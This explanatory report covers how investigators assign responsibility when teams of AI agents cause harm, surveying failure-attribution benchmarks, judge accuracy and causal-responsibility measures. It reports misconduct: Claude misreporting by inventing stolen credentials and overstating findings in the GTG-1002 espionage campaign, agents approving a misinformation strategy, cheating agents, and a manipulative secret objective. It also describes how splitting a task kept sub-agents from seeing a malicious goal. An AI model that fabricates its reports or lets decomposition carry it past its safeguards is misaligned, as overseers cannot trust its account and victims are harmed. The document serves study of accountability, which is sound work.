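Across the business-consulting tasks, team members with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics, which single agents always did consider. But the teams also differed from the single agents in other ways. When some members objected, the others ignored them and left them off later emails, so more knowledge alone might not have changed the result.

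The gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not shrink on a task about recommending news articles. The researchers found no general gap with the two OpenAI models they tried. An investigator who reruns a worker on a newer model could therefore get the wrong answer about the old one.

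DecompBench provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Its agents refused most harmful tasks when they could see the whole task, but they were also asked to carry out all of it. A worker that learns the goal but does only a small part might refuse less often.

Counting refusals can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, Li (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a secret objective to push users towards one of two options, by deception if necessary. When the model saw this objective, it recommended the favoured option in 14.8% of replies and the other option in 30.4%. Li then had two further instances rewrite the objective first, so that the instance talking to the user saw the preferred option but none of the manipulative instructions. That instance recommended the favoured option in 26.0% of replies and the other in 6.4%. The remaining replies in each set-up recommended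 neither option. Li tested only one model, and the two set-ups differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what caused the change. Still, an investigator who counted only open refusals would have missed it, whereas comparing the content of a worker's output with and without the goal can reveal it.

When workers act honestly but their combined work causes harm, telling them more may only partly fix the problem. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), several models each estimated probabilities for part of a larger question, and their answers were sometimes inconsistent with each other. Explaining how the parts were connected reduced the inconsistencies in some cases but never removed them, and in three cases it made them worse.

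### What the sub-agents knew in the GTG-1002 campaign

The cyber-espionage campaign by the group GTG-1002 shows how hard these questions can be to answer in practice. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The human operators chose the goal and picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to an active attack, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and what data to take and keep. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

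Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude gave other instances sub-tasks such as scanning for weaknesses and testing credentials. According to Anthropic, these sub-agents had no access to "the broader malicious context". The operators also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Many sub-agents therefore received information that was both incomplete and false.

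It is less clear what Claude knew at the level above the workers. Anthropic writes that Claude broke the attacks into parts, but also that "orchestration logic" kept track of progress and combined results across sessions. That logic may have been ordinary software, in which case perhaps no single instance saw the whole campaign. Claude also kept files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had stolen and how far each attack had got. An instance that opened one of these files to resume an attack would have learned much more than its task required. The report includes no transcripts, so outside readers can't tell how often this happened.

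Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check what it reported.

Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude was receiving thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic took ten more days to map the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Its investigators could see only what the group did with Claude, so if the operators used other models, those models' part in the campaign would be missing from the report.

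### When ignorance excuses a worker

In some cases, a worker that did not know the goal seems to bear no responsibility for the harm. A and B in the lending example had ordinary requests and no sign of trouble. The same goes for workers given most of the sub-tasks in DecompBench.

The claim is weaker when the worker's context contained warning signs. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude extracted password hashes, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Professional security testers break into systems with the owner's permission, so a request to scan a network or test a password is weak evidence of a crime. Testers have far less reason to rank a client's secrets by intelligence value. An instance asked to do that could have suspected espionage even if nobody had mentioned it.

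A worker can also respond to a warning without knowing the overall goal. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents were given the harmless job of checking a server's free disk space. Their credentials worked, but the server displayed a notice denying them access. Claude Code agents stopped, even though their instructions said they had permission, because they gave the notice more authority. The researchers ran Claude Code only twice in each condition, so the result does not show that it would always stop. But not knowing the overall goal does not excuse an agent that reads such a notice and carries on.

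Shen and colleagues describe a worker with even less of an excuse. Two agents were building a system to recommend news articles. One devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the other to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, so it knew enough to see the problem. The request for approval gave it a direct chance to object, but it approved the strategy without comment.

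In harder cases, blame depends largely on how observant a worker ought to be. Claude Opus 5 noticed one warning every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often left it out of its reports. The comparison is slightly unfair to Haiku, because Opus 5 wrote its instructions and asked only for a summary of the files. But if Haiku would usually miss such a sign, it makes more sense to blame the choice of Haiku for the job than the instance that missed it.

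An investigator can test whether a worker should have noticed a warning it missed by giving its context to many fresh instances of the same model and then to a stronger one. If the same model usually notices the warning, the original worker's failure was a lapse. If only the stronger model does, the people who chose the weaker one need to explain that choice. If neither does, the worker's ignorance is a good excuse. Even a worker that noticed the warning may not have intended the harm, since it could have known about the outcome without acting in order to bring it about.

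## Locating the agent and step where things went wrong

An investigator who knows what each agent knew must still find the agent and step responsible for the failure, a task called failure attribution. Engineers used to do this by reading logs. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate it, mostly by giving the log to a language model, which they call a judge. The best methods now find the right step in about half of short runs and about a third of longer ones. That is accurate enough to decide where to start reading, but not to settle who was at fault.

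### Two definitions of the responsible step

Most researchers describe a run as a list of steps, numbered 1 to T, with exactly one agent acting at each step. The outcome, Z, is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Given a failed run, the task is to name a step, t*, and the agent that acted at it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

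t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t changes Z from 1 to 0

Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark of complete traces, choose the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t ends with Z = 1

Suppose that in the financial report example, worker C invents a revenue figure at step 2 and D calculates a trend from it at step 3. At step 4 a verifier, whose job is to compare the figures with the filings, approves the work, and A sends the report to the user at step 5. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the report, because a verifier that did its job would have sent the figure back. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, C is responsible because its error came first. Chen and colleagues' rule makes the verifier responsible, since failure became inevitable only when it approved the work.

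The first formula assumes that correcting step t makes all later steps correct too, so it would also erase any unrelated later mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the rest of the run unfold from the correction, which comes closer to what would really have happened. Read literally, the second formula would nearly always point to a late step, since some later agent might happen to notice the error. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a later agent had the explicit job of catching it.

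An investigator should report both steps. If the company fixed only C, it would still have a verifier that approves invented figures.

### Who&When and the starting point of 2025

Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, in May 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and these produced 126 logs of at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The questions came from two public test sets and required work such as searching the web and reading files.

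Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then tried three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. In the first, it received the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it received the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it flagged as a mistake. The third was a binary search, in which GPT-4o repeatedly picked the half of the remaining log that it judged to contain the mistake, until one step remained. The figures below are averages over short and long logs, with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the question.

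| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, came from different methods. A judge that reads the whole log can compare agents, but it then has to find one step in a long text. A judge that goes step by step avoids that search, but it may stop at an error that a later agent corrected. The best step score was barely above chance, and on the longest logs the step scores of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

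Combining the methods helped a little. When the judge first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs, up from 7.9%. This took almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading. A single reading came within five steps of the right one in 43% of the long logs, so a rough location was much easier to get.

### Accuracy in 2026

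Newer models do far better on these logs without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of short logs and 82.1% of long ones, and the right step in 50.8% and 35.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on steps in the short logs but scored 25.0% in the long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 points and small differences between models mean little.

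Better methods also helped an old model. With a method from Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the faulty step in 50.0% of short logs and 32.8% of long ones, without seeing the correct answer. The method starts from the final wrong answer and traces back through the information behind it. It then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where someone corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidate steps, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, accuracy on short logs fell to 33.3%.

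On longer runs, much of the progress has been in using fewer tokens. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the handoffs between agents back from the final result and shows the judge full details only of the steps that helped produce it. One of its two test sets, LongRCA, has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In the paper's main comparisons, the method beat the most accurate of ten earlier methods by two to three percentage points while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

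The highest scores come from trained attributors, which are smaller models that learn from labelled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3% on the TracerTraj benchmark, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 32.7% when prompted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9% of runs on Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. Its system compares the words and word fragments in each step and learns which step in a run looks most like the error, without using a language model. But when trained and tested on Chen and colleagues' runs, the same system found the right step in only 27.1%.

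| Method | Runs | Source of the failures | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short / long | Agents' own mistakes | 51% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a graph (Bakish and colleagues) | Who&When, short / long | Agents' own mistakes | 55% / 29% |
| GPT-4o, tracing errors back (Liao and colleagues) | Who&When, short / long | Agents' own mistakes | 50% / 33% |
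| Trained attributor (Jiang and colleagues) | TracerTraj | Includes injected errors | 63% |
| Trained attributor (Duan and colleagues) | Who&When Pro | Injected errors | 91% |
| Trained attributor (Duan and colleagues) | Chen and colleagues' benchmark | Agents' own mistakes | 27% |

The source of the failures probably explains much of the gap. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by injecting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. Its labels are unusually trustworthy because the researchers know which change caused each failure. But injected errors can be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to why the run failed.

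*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. In one, the agent declares that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. Spotting this mistake should require comparing the two steps, but a simple classifier that read each step separately picked the faulty one in all 311 runs. The recorded reasoning also nearly always stopped right after the injected error. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

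On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that was given only the words of the current step. Each found 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier found more of the injected errors than GPT-4.1 (65.7% to 48.1%) but fewer of the mistakes the agents had made themselves (20.0% to 54.5%). Someone investigating a real incident should therefore give little weight to scores on injected errors.

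### What the judge's answer leaves out

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether judges fail because they lack the relevant information or because they don't use it. They studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As each model read a log, they recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of each step. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from those numbers.

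The probes usually did much better than the models' own answers. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompt found 14.3% of the steps where things went wrong in short logs, and the probe found 47.6%. In long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

Some of a model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to draw on, tended to focus on the faulty step, but other heads had more influence on the answer. To close this gap, the researchers took a vote among the first group and added the result to the signals of the second, a technique they call grafting. Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2% on short logs and 10.7% on long ones.

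This suggests that a judge is weak partly because some information in its internal processing doesn't reach its answer. The size of this gap is less certain. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled logs, so they may have picked up patterns specific to this dataset, much like Xu and Gao's classifier. The result also doesn't show that large models have the same gap. Both techniques require access to a model's internals, which an investigator who uses a model through a company's interface does not have.

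### Choosing a judge, a trained attributor or a replay

A prompted judge is the natural choice for a single unfamiliar incident because it needs no labelled examples. It is better to ask it for a ranked list of suspect steps, with the evidence for each, than for a single answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) recommends sampling several answers and combining models from different families, which gave better rankings in the paper's tests than sampling one model three times.

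A trained attributor makes sense for a company that runs the same system every day and has labelled many of its real failures. It is cheap enough to check every run, but may not work as well on other systems. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, it found 22.4% of the faulty steps, fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro found with a prompt alone. *StepFinder* (2026) presents an attributor that gives extra weight to early steps and beats prompted judges on Who&When. On Chen and colleagues' runs, it found only 11.0% of the faulty steps, even after Duan and colleagues retrained it on those runs.

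Either tool can reveal a weak part of a system even if it is often wrong about individual runs. Zhang and colleagues' three methods all correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures.

Replay, which means running part of the episode again with one step changed, is worth the resources when a finding will have consequences and the investigator can restore the system safely. It works best on a short list of suspects that a judge has already produced. Some methods described as "counterfactual verification" don't replay anything. Liao and colleagues, for instance, ask a model to imagine the repaired run. An actual replay gives stronger evidence but can still mislead. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination, so different replays can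 implicate different agents or steps.

### Recognising a wrong attribution

An unstable answer is the easiest warning sign to check for. If a judge names a different step when someone reruns it or rewords the question, its first answer deserves little trust. Xia and colleagues consider a single reading too fragile for long runs. In their system, several evaluators review the judge's first guess and vote, with more confident votes counting for more. Neither the first guess nor the vote was accurate enough alone, so the researchers then use this feedback to train the judge further.

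Showing evaluators an earlier guess can bias their verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked the same database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had first seen a false warning attributed to an expert still failed the run. Second opinions are safer when the judges can't see each other's verdicts. *AECG* (2026) uses two separately sampled judges, either of which may decline to answer. Separate judges can still agree on a wrong verdict, because models often make the same mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about adding more automated readers, and argues that "unresolved" is the correct verdict when the evidence fits several causes.

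A judge may also blame whichever agent acted last. Late errors tend to be more visible, while an early planning mistake may cause no trouble for many steps. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o found 52% of the responsible steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Blaming the last step can still score well on a benchmark. On runs from two video-analysis systems, Xu and Gao found that always guessing the final step was right 63.3% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. An investigator can test for this bias by adding harmless steps after the suspected one and seeing whether the blame moves. They can also check whether the accused agent introduced the error or only repeated it.

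The third problem is that human experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The experts often disagreed about how the agents should have worked. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code. Because the benchmark accepts only one answer, a judge can lose points for a reasonable choice.

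In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are. Their evidence only partly supports this. They scored each model on how well it ranked the steps that most experts had marked, where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. On longer runs it scored 0.44 against 0.13, which is well above chance but far from perfect.

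A precise definition may reduce the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators had one, and before any discussion their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Harm without a failed task

These benchmarks consist almost entirely of failed tasks, but many joint harms come from tasks that succeed. In the lending example, the credit score may predict repayment very well. The bank would then count the run as a success (Z = 0), and a judge looking for a mistake would find none, because all three agents did their work competently.

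In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, a judge that treated the operators' goal as the task would flag the steps where Claude invented credentials, because they hindered the attack, and pass over the steps that stole data. An investigator therefore has to redefine Z as 1 when the harm occurs and tell the judge what harm to look for. Little is known about how accurately judges can do this, since the scores above are for a different task.

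The assumption of a single culprit causes more trouble. In the lending example, if both workers sent their data, correcting just one of them would not have prevented the harm. P's step is the only one whose correction alone would have prevented it, so a method that looks for one decisive error would identify P and leave out both workers, even if both had known that the manager wanted to exclude an ethnic group. Dividing responsibility among several contributors requires a different measure.

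Some benchmarks allow more than one agent to be at fault, but results on them have been poor so far. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on 600 conversations from the Aegis benchmark, and it named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of them. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct sets, it scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. *AgentEval* (2026) reports a related weakness in its own method, which traces errors back through a graph of the workflow. Of the method's wrong attributions, 41% occurred where independent earlier failures met at a single step.

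Sometimes the fault lies in the team's instructions rather than with any agent. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions made many agents cheat before they had seen anyone else do it. A judge that had to name an agent would probably have picked whichever cheated first, but its replacement would have been given the same sentence and could have cheated too.

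## Dividing causal responsibility among several agents

A method that looks for a single culprit would identify P in the lending example and leave out both workers, A and B. Such methods rely on the but-for test, under which an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. P passes the test, but A and B both fail it because P needed data from only one of them, even though P could not have built the score if both had sent nothing. If the bank had also run a second copy of P on the same data, P would fail too, and the test would identify no cause.

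### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible test for actual causation, meaning what caused one particular outcome. The investigator still changes an action and checks whether the outcome changes, but may first alter some of the surrounding facts, as long as those alterations alone do not remove the outcome. The action is a cause if the outcome depends on it in at least one such altered situation. To test A, the investigator can suppose that B sent nothing. The harm then occurs if A sends the postcodes but not otherwise, so A is a cause, and the same reasoning shows that B is too.

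Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition lets the investigator hold facts fixed only at their actual values. A and B then form one joint cause, because removing both prevents the harm but removing either one alone does not.

Holding facts fixed helps when one agent's contribution preempts another's. Suppose P's script uses B's shopping records only if A's postcode table is missing. The table was there, so the script produced the score from A's postcodes and never used B's records. The but-for test still doesn't count A as a cause, because P would have used B's records instead. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that P never used B's records and then remove A's postcodes. The harm then doesn't occur, so A is a cause and B is not. The investigator can do this only if the logs show which tables P read.

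### Degree of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no test into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

In this formula, k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the action becomes a but-for cause. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six voters has degree 1, because switching one vote would change the result. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

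In the lending example, P is already a but-for cause, so k is 0 and P's degree is 1. A's data becomes decisive after one other change, the removal of B's data, so A has degree 1/2. B has degree 1/2 for the same reason.

These numbers match people's judgments of groups reasonably well. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group that had to count triangles. The measure predicted these judgments better than a simple but-for model did.

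An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

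To apply this to worker A, suppose that before sending the postcodes it should have considered three situations:

| Situation | Probability | A's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The postcodes go to a harmless use | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only the postcodes make the score stand in for ethnicity | 0.06 | 1 |
| Another worker's data would be enough as well | 0.04 | 1/2 |

A's degree of blame is 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.08, far below its degree of responsibility. P had both data sets and knew what the score was for. If P should have seen a 70% chance of shutting out a group, its degree of blame would be 0.7.

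The phrase "should have" changes the result in Chockler and Halpern's example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. The degree of blame may be 0 given what the doctor believed, but it is high if the doctor should have read about the side effect and checked for it. Investigators can't read the probabilities an AI agent assigned, or those it should have assigned, off a transcript. Giving A's context to fresh instances of the same model shows roughly how foreseeable the danger was, but the figures in the table would still be an investigator's estimates.

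### Shapley values for the lending example

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the lending example they add up to 2, so an investigator who wants to divide responsibility into shares needs a different measure. The usual choice is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, the investigator lists every order in which the agents could join one at a time and, for each order, identifies the agent whose arrival first makes the harm possible. An agent's share is the proportion of orders in which it is that agent.

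| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival completes the harm |
|---|---|
| P, A, B | A |
| P, B, A | B |
| A, P, B | P |
| A, B, P | P |
| B, P, A | P |
| B, A, P | P |

P completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. A and B each complete it in one order and get 1/6. The orders are a way to try every combination of agents without favouring any agent, and they do not represent when the agents acted.

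A has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 but a Shapley value of 1/6 because the two measure different things. The degree of responsibility measures how close an agent's action came to being decisive, given what the others did. It is useful for deciding what to fix: blocking P alone would have prevented the harm, whereas blocking A would have prevented it only with one further change. The Shapley value divides the whole outcome among the agents, so each agent's share also depends on how many others were involved. Chockler and Halpern point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and any winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1. If only the winning voters count as participants, their Shapley values are 1 and 1/100.

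*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) finds that Shapley values lack a desirable property, roughly that an agent should not be able to lower its share by performing worse. It proposes "average participation" instead, which takes every possible group of agents, divides any harm the group causes equally among the members without whom the group would not cause it, and averages the results. In the lending example, this gives P 2/7 and each worker 1/14, leaving 4/7 of the harm unassigned. The method never blames any agent too much, but the unassigned share would be awkward for anyone who has to divide up a loss.

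### Replaying a system that behaves randomly

These calculations assumed a known formula for the harm. In a real case, the investigator must replay the episode many times and compare how often the harm occurs, as in the disclosure test. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that even a model set to choose its most likely output can give different outputs for the same input when a company hosts it, because small rounding differences depend on how the server groups requests.

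Suppose that a worker's message came shortly before a harmful action. The investigator restores the system to that moment and runs it 30 times with the message and 30 times without it. Harm occurs in 18 of the 30 runs with the message (60%) and 6 of the 30 without it (20%). The difference is 0.40, and its approximate 95% interval is:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) = 0.40 ± 0.23

The message probably raised the risk by between 0.17 and 0.63. This range is enough to conclude that the message mattered, but too wide to say how much. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 154 runs of each kind.

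The same figures also bear on whether the message caused the harm in the original incident. If the message never prevents harm, two thirds of the harmful runs (0.40/0.60) would have been harmless without it. Chockler and Halpern use this reasoning for a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is one third.

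Replay cannot show whether the actual incident was one of those two thirds. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that several causal models can fit the same probabilities and still differ on what would have happened in one particular run. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) deals with this by drawing many sets of random conditions that fit the record and averaging the degrees of responsibility across them. In its tests on card games, the estimate was sometimes poor even with unlimited computing power, because the record contained too little information about those conditions.

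### What to put in place of a removed message

"Without the message" can mean several things, and each version tests something different.

| Replacement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the other agents needed a message at all |
| A new message from the same agent in the same situation | Whether the harm came from this message or from how the agent usually behaves |
| A harmless message of similar length | Whether the content mattered |
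| A corrected message | Whether better work by this agent would have prevented the harm |

An empty message can be misleading because it is so unusual. P might treat it as a technical fault and stop, which would make A's postcodes look more important than they were.

Shah mainly uses the second option but finds a problem with it. Suppose a run has four steps and only the third matters, because the agent makes a harmful decision there 60% of the time. If the investigator redraws step 1, the agent also has to take the later steps again, so the harm occurs in only 60% of the replays. Step 1 therefore appears to have caused the harm, although it had no effect on it. Redrawing step 2 or 3 gives the same result, while after redrawing step 4 the harm still occurs in every replay. Shah therefore picks the latest step with a clear effect, which is step 3. This assumes that the steps form a single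 sequence, but agents that work in parallel often have no clear latest step.

Shah also uses replay to estimate Shapley values. In one test on an artificial system, two steps led to failure only if both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third one. They added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of agents. Three agents form eight combinations, so running each 30 times takes 240 runs, but ten agents would need 30,720. Shah therefore randomly samples the orders in which agents are added. The tests used artificial systems and simulated tools, so the method is still unproven on real incidents.

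### When later agents adapt

Removing a message also changes what the other agents do next. If A had sent no postcodes, P might have looked them up itself, and the harm would have occurred anyway. The investigator could let P respond freely, which shows what would have happened without the message, or hold P to its original actions, which isolates the message's direct effect.

Stelios Triantafyllou and his co-authors have studied this problem in the most detail, using decision processes, which are mathematical models of agents that act over time. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can overrule it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in, so it would be wrong to conclude that the alternative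 treatment was better. To measure the part of the effect that runs through the clinician, the researchers keep the original recommendation but let the clinician act as if it had been different. In the lending example, this would mean keeping A's real table while P acts as it would have without the table.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total effect of an action into parts. In one simulated case, treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. About 46% of that effect would have come from the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and 54% from changes in the patient's condition.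 The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses should receive 73.5% of the blame for this action.

Their method can assign too little responsibility to orchestrators. In another experiment, a language model planned the work of two agents that delivered objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions. Because the planner could act only through the other agents, the method still attributed none of the effect to the planner and all of it to the agent that followed the new instructions. An orchestrator such as P often acts only through other agents too.

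Defining a cause is also difficult when agents adapt to each other's actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2022 paper studies decentralised decision processes, in which each agent may have only part of the information. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. A definition that holds the poisoned wine fixed counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The paper's own definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause. It also counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario.

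The paper also points out a loophole in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons the water once, and would not otherwise have tried, has degree 1. One who would have tried again if the first attempt had not happened has degree 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes. This flaw is serious when agents retry failed steps by default, since their persistence would lower their responsibility. The paper fixes it by not counting changes to the agent's own later actions.

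The researchers tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games, asking which of two teammates' moves had kept them from winning. In games where the teammates made 12 moves between them, Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly treated at least two moves as causes half of the time. Correcting the errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility, with the largest change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on how the researchers calculated them. These are worst cases, but they show that the choice of definition can matter as much as the evidence.

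### Audita and its tests

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for auditing groups of agents. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect each message should have. When something goes wrong, the system works in three stages.

Audita first checks whether each command's stated effect happened and contributed to the outcome. If a command told a robot arm to move but a safety lock stopped it, Audita rules out that command as a cause. It then calculates degrees of responsibility for the remaining messages and for required actions that nobody took, such as a missing order to halt. Finally, it reruns the episode without each suspected cause and drops any whose removal does not reduce the harm. The replay is exact if the model and its environment are fixed and the server handles one request at a time. For company-hosted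 models, Audita can only compare rates over repeated runs.

Audita also checks whether an agent broke a rule that applied to it, and reports this separately from whether the agent caused the harm. It can therefore find that an agent did one without the other.

Du and Chen first tested the system on a group of agents that solved school maths problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers, and a verifier. They introduced faults and collected 145 failures over three sets of runs. In 138 of them, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible, so any method that names only one agent would have missed at least one other. The table shows how far each method's results were from the correct degrees of responsibility, where 0 is perfect.

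| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Replay of one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without its rules on duties | 0.408 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Without information about what each agent was supposed to do, Audita did no better than replaying one step at a time, so its lead here came from that information. With Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the study, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita (0.041 compared with 0.111).

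The second test used more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents, with causal patterns drawn from 42 public accident records. Audita found the correct degrees of responsibility every time. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language model judges always blamed an agent, even when "none" was an option. Audita's perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed, because its answers and the correct answers both come from Chockler and Halpern's measure combined with the agents' duties. Shapley values scored badly partly because they measure something else. The finding that the judges always blamed an agent, even when none was at fault, is more useful to investigators.

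Audita has practical limits too. The time for an exact calculation doubles with each extra suspect and exceeds one second at about eight suspects. The system also covers only what agents send through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, although it did not attribute any to the wrong agents. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the three judge methods.

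### Choosing a baseline and counting agents

Each agent's share depends on what the investigator assumes would have happened if an agent had been absent. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are based on the assumption that a missing worker sends nothing and P continues without its data. If P would have fetched the postcodes itself, the harm depends on P alone, and the shares become 1, 0 and 0.

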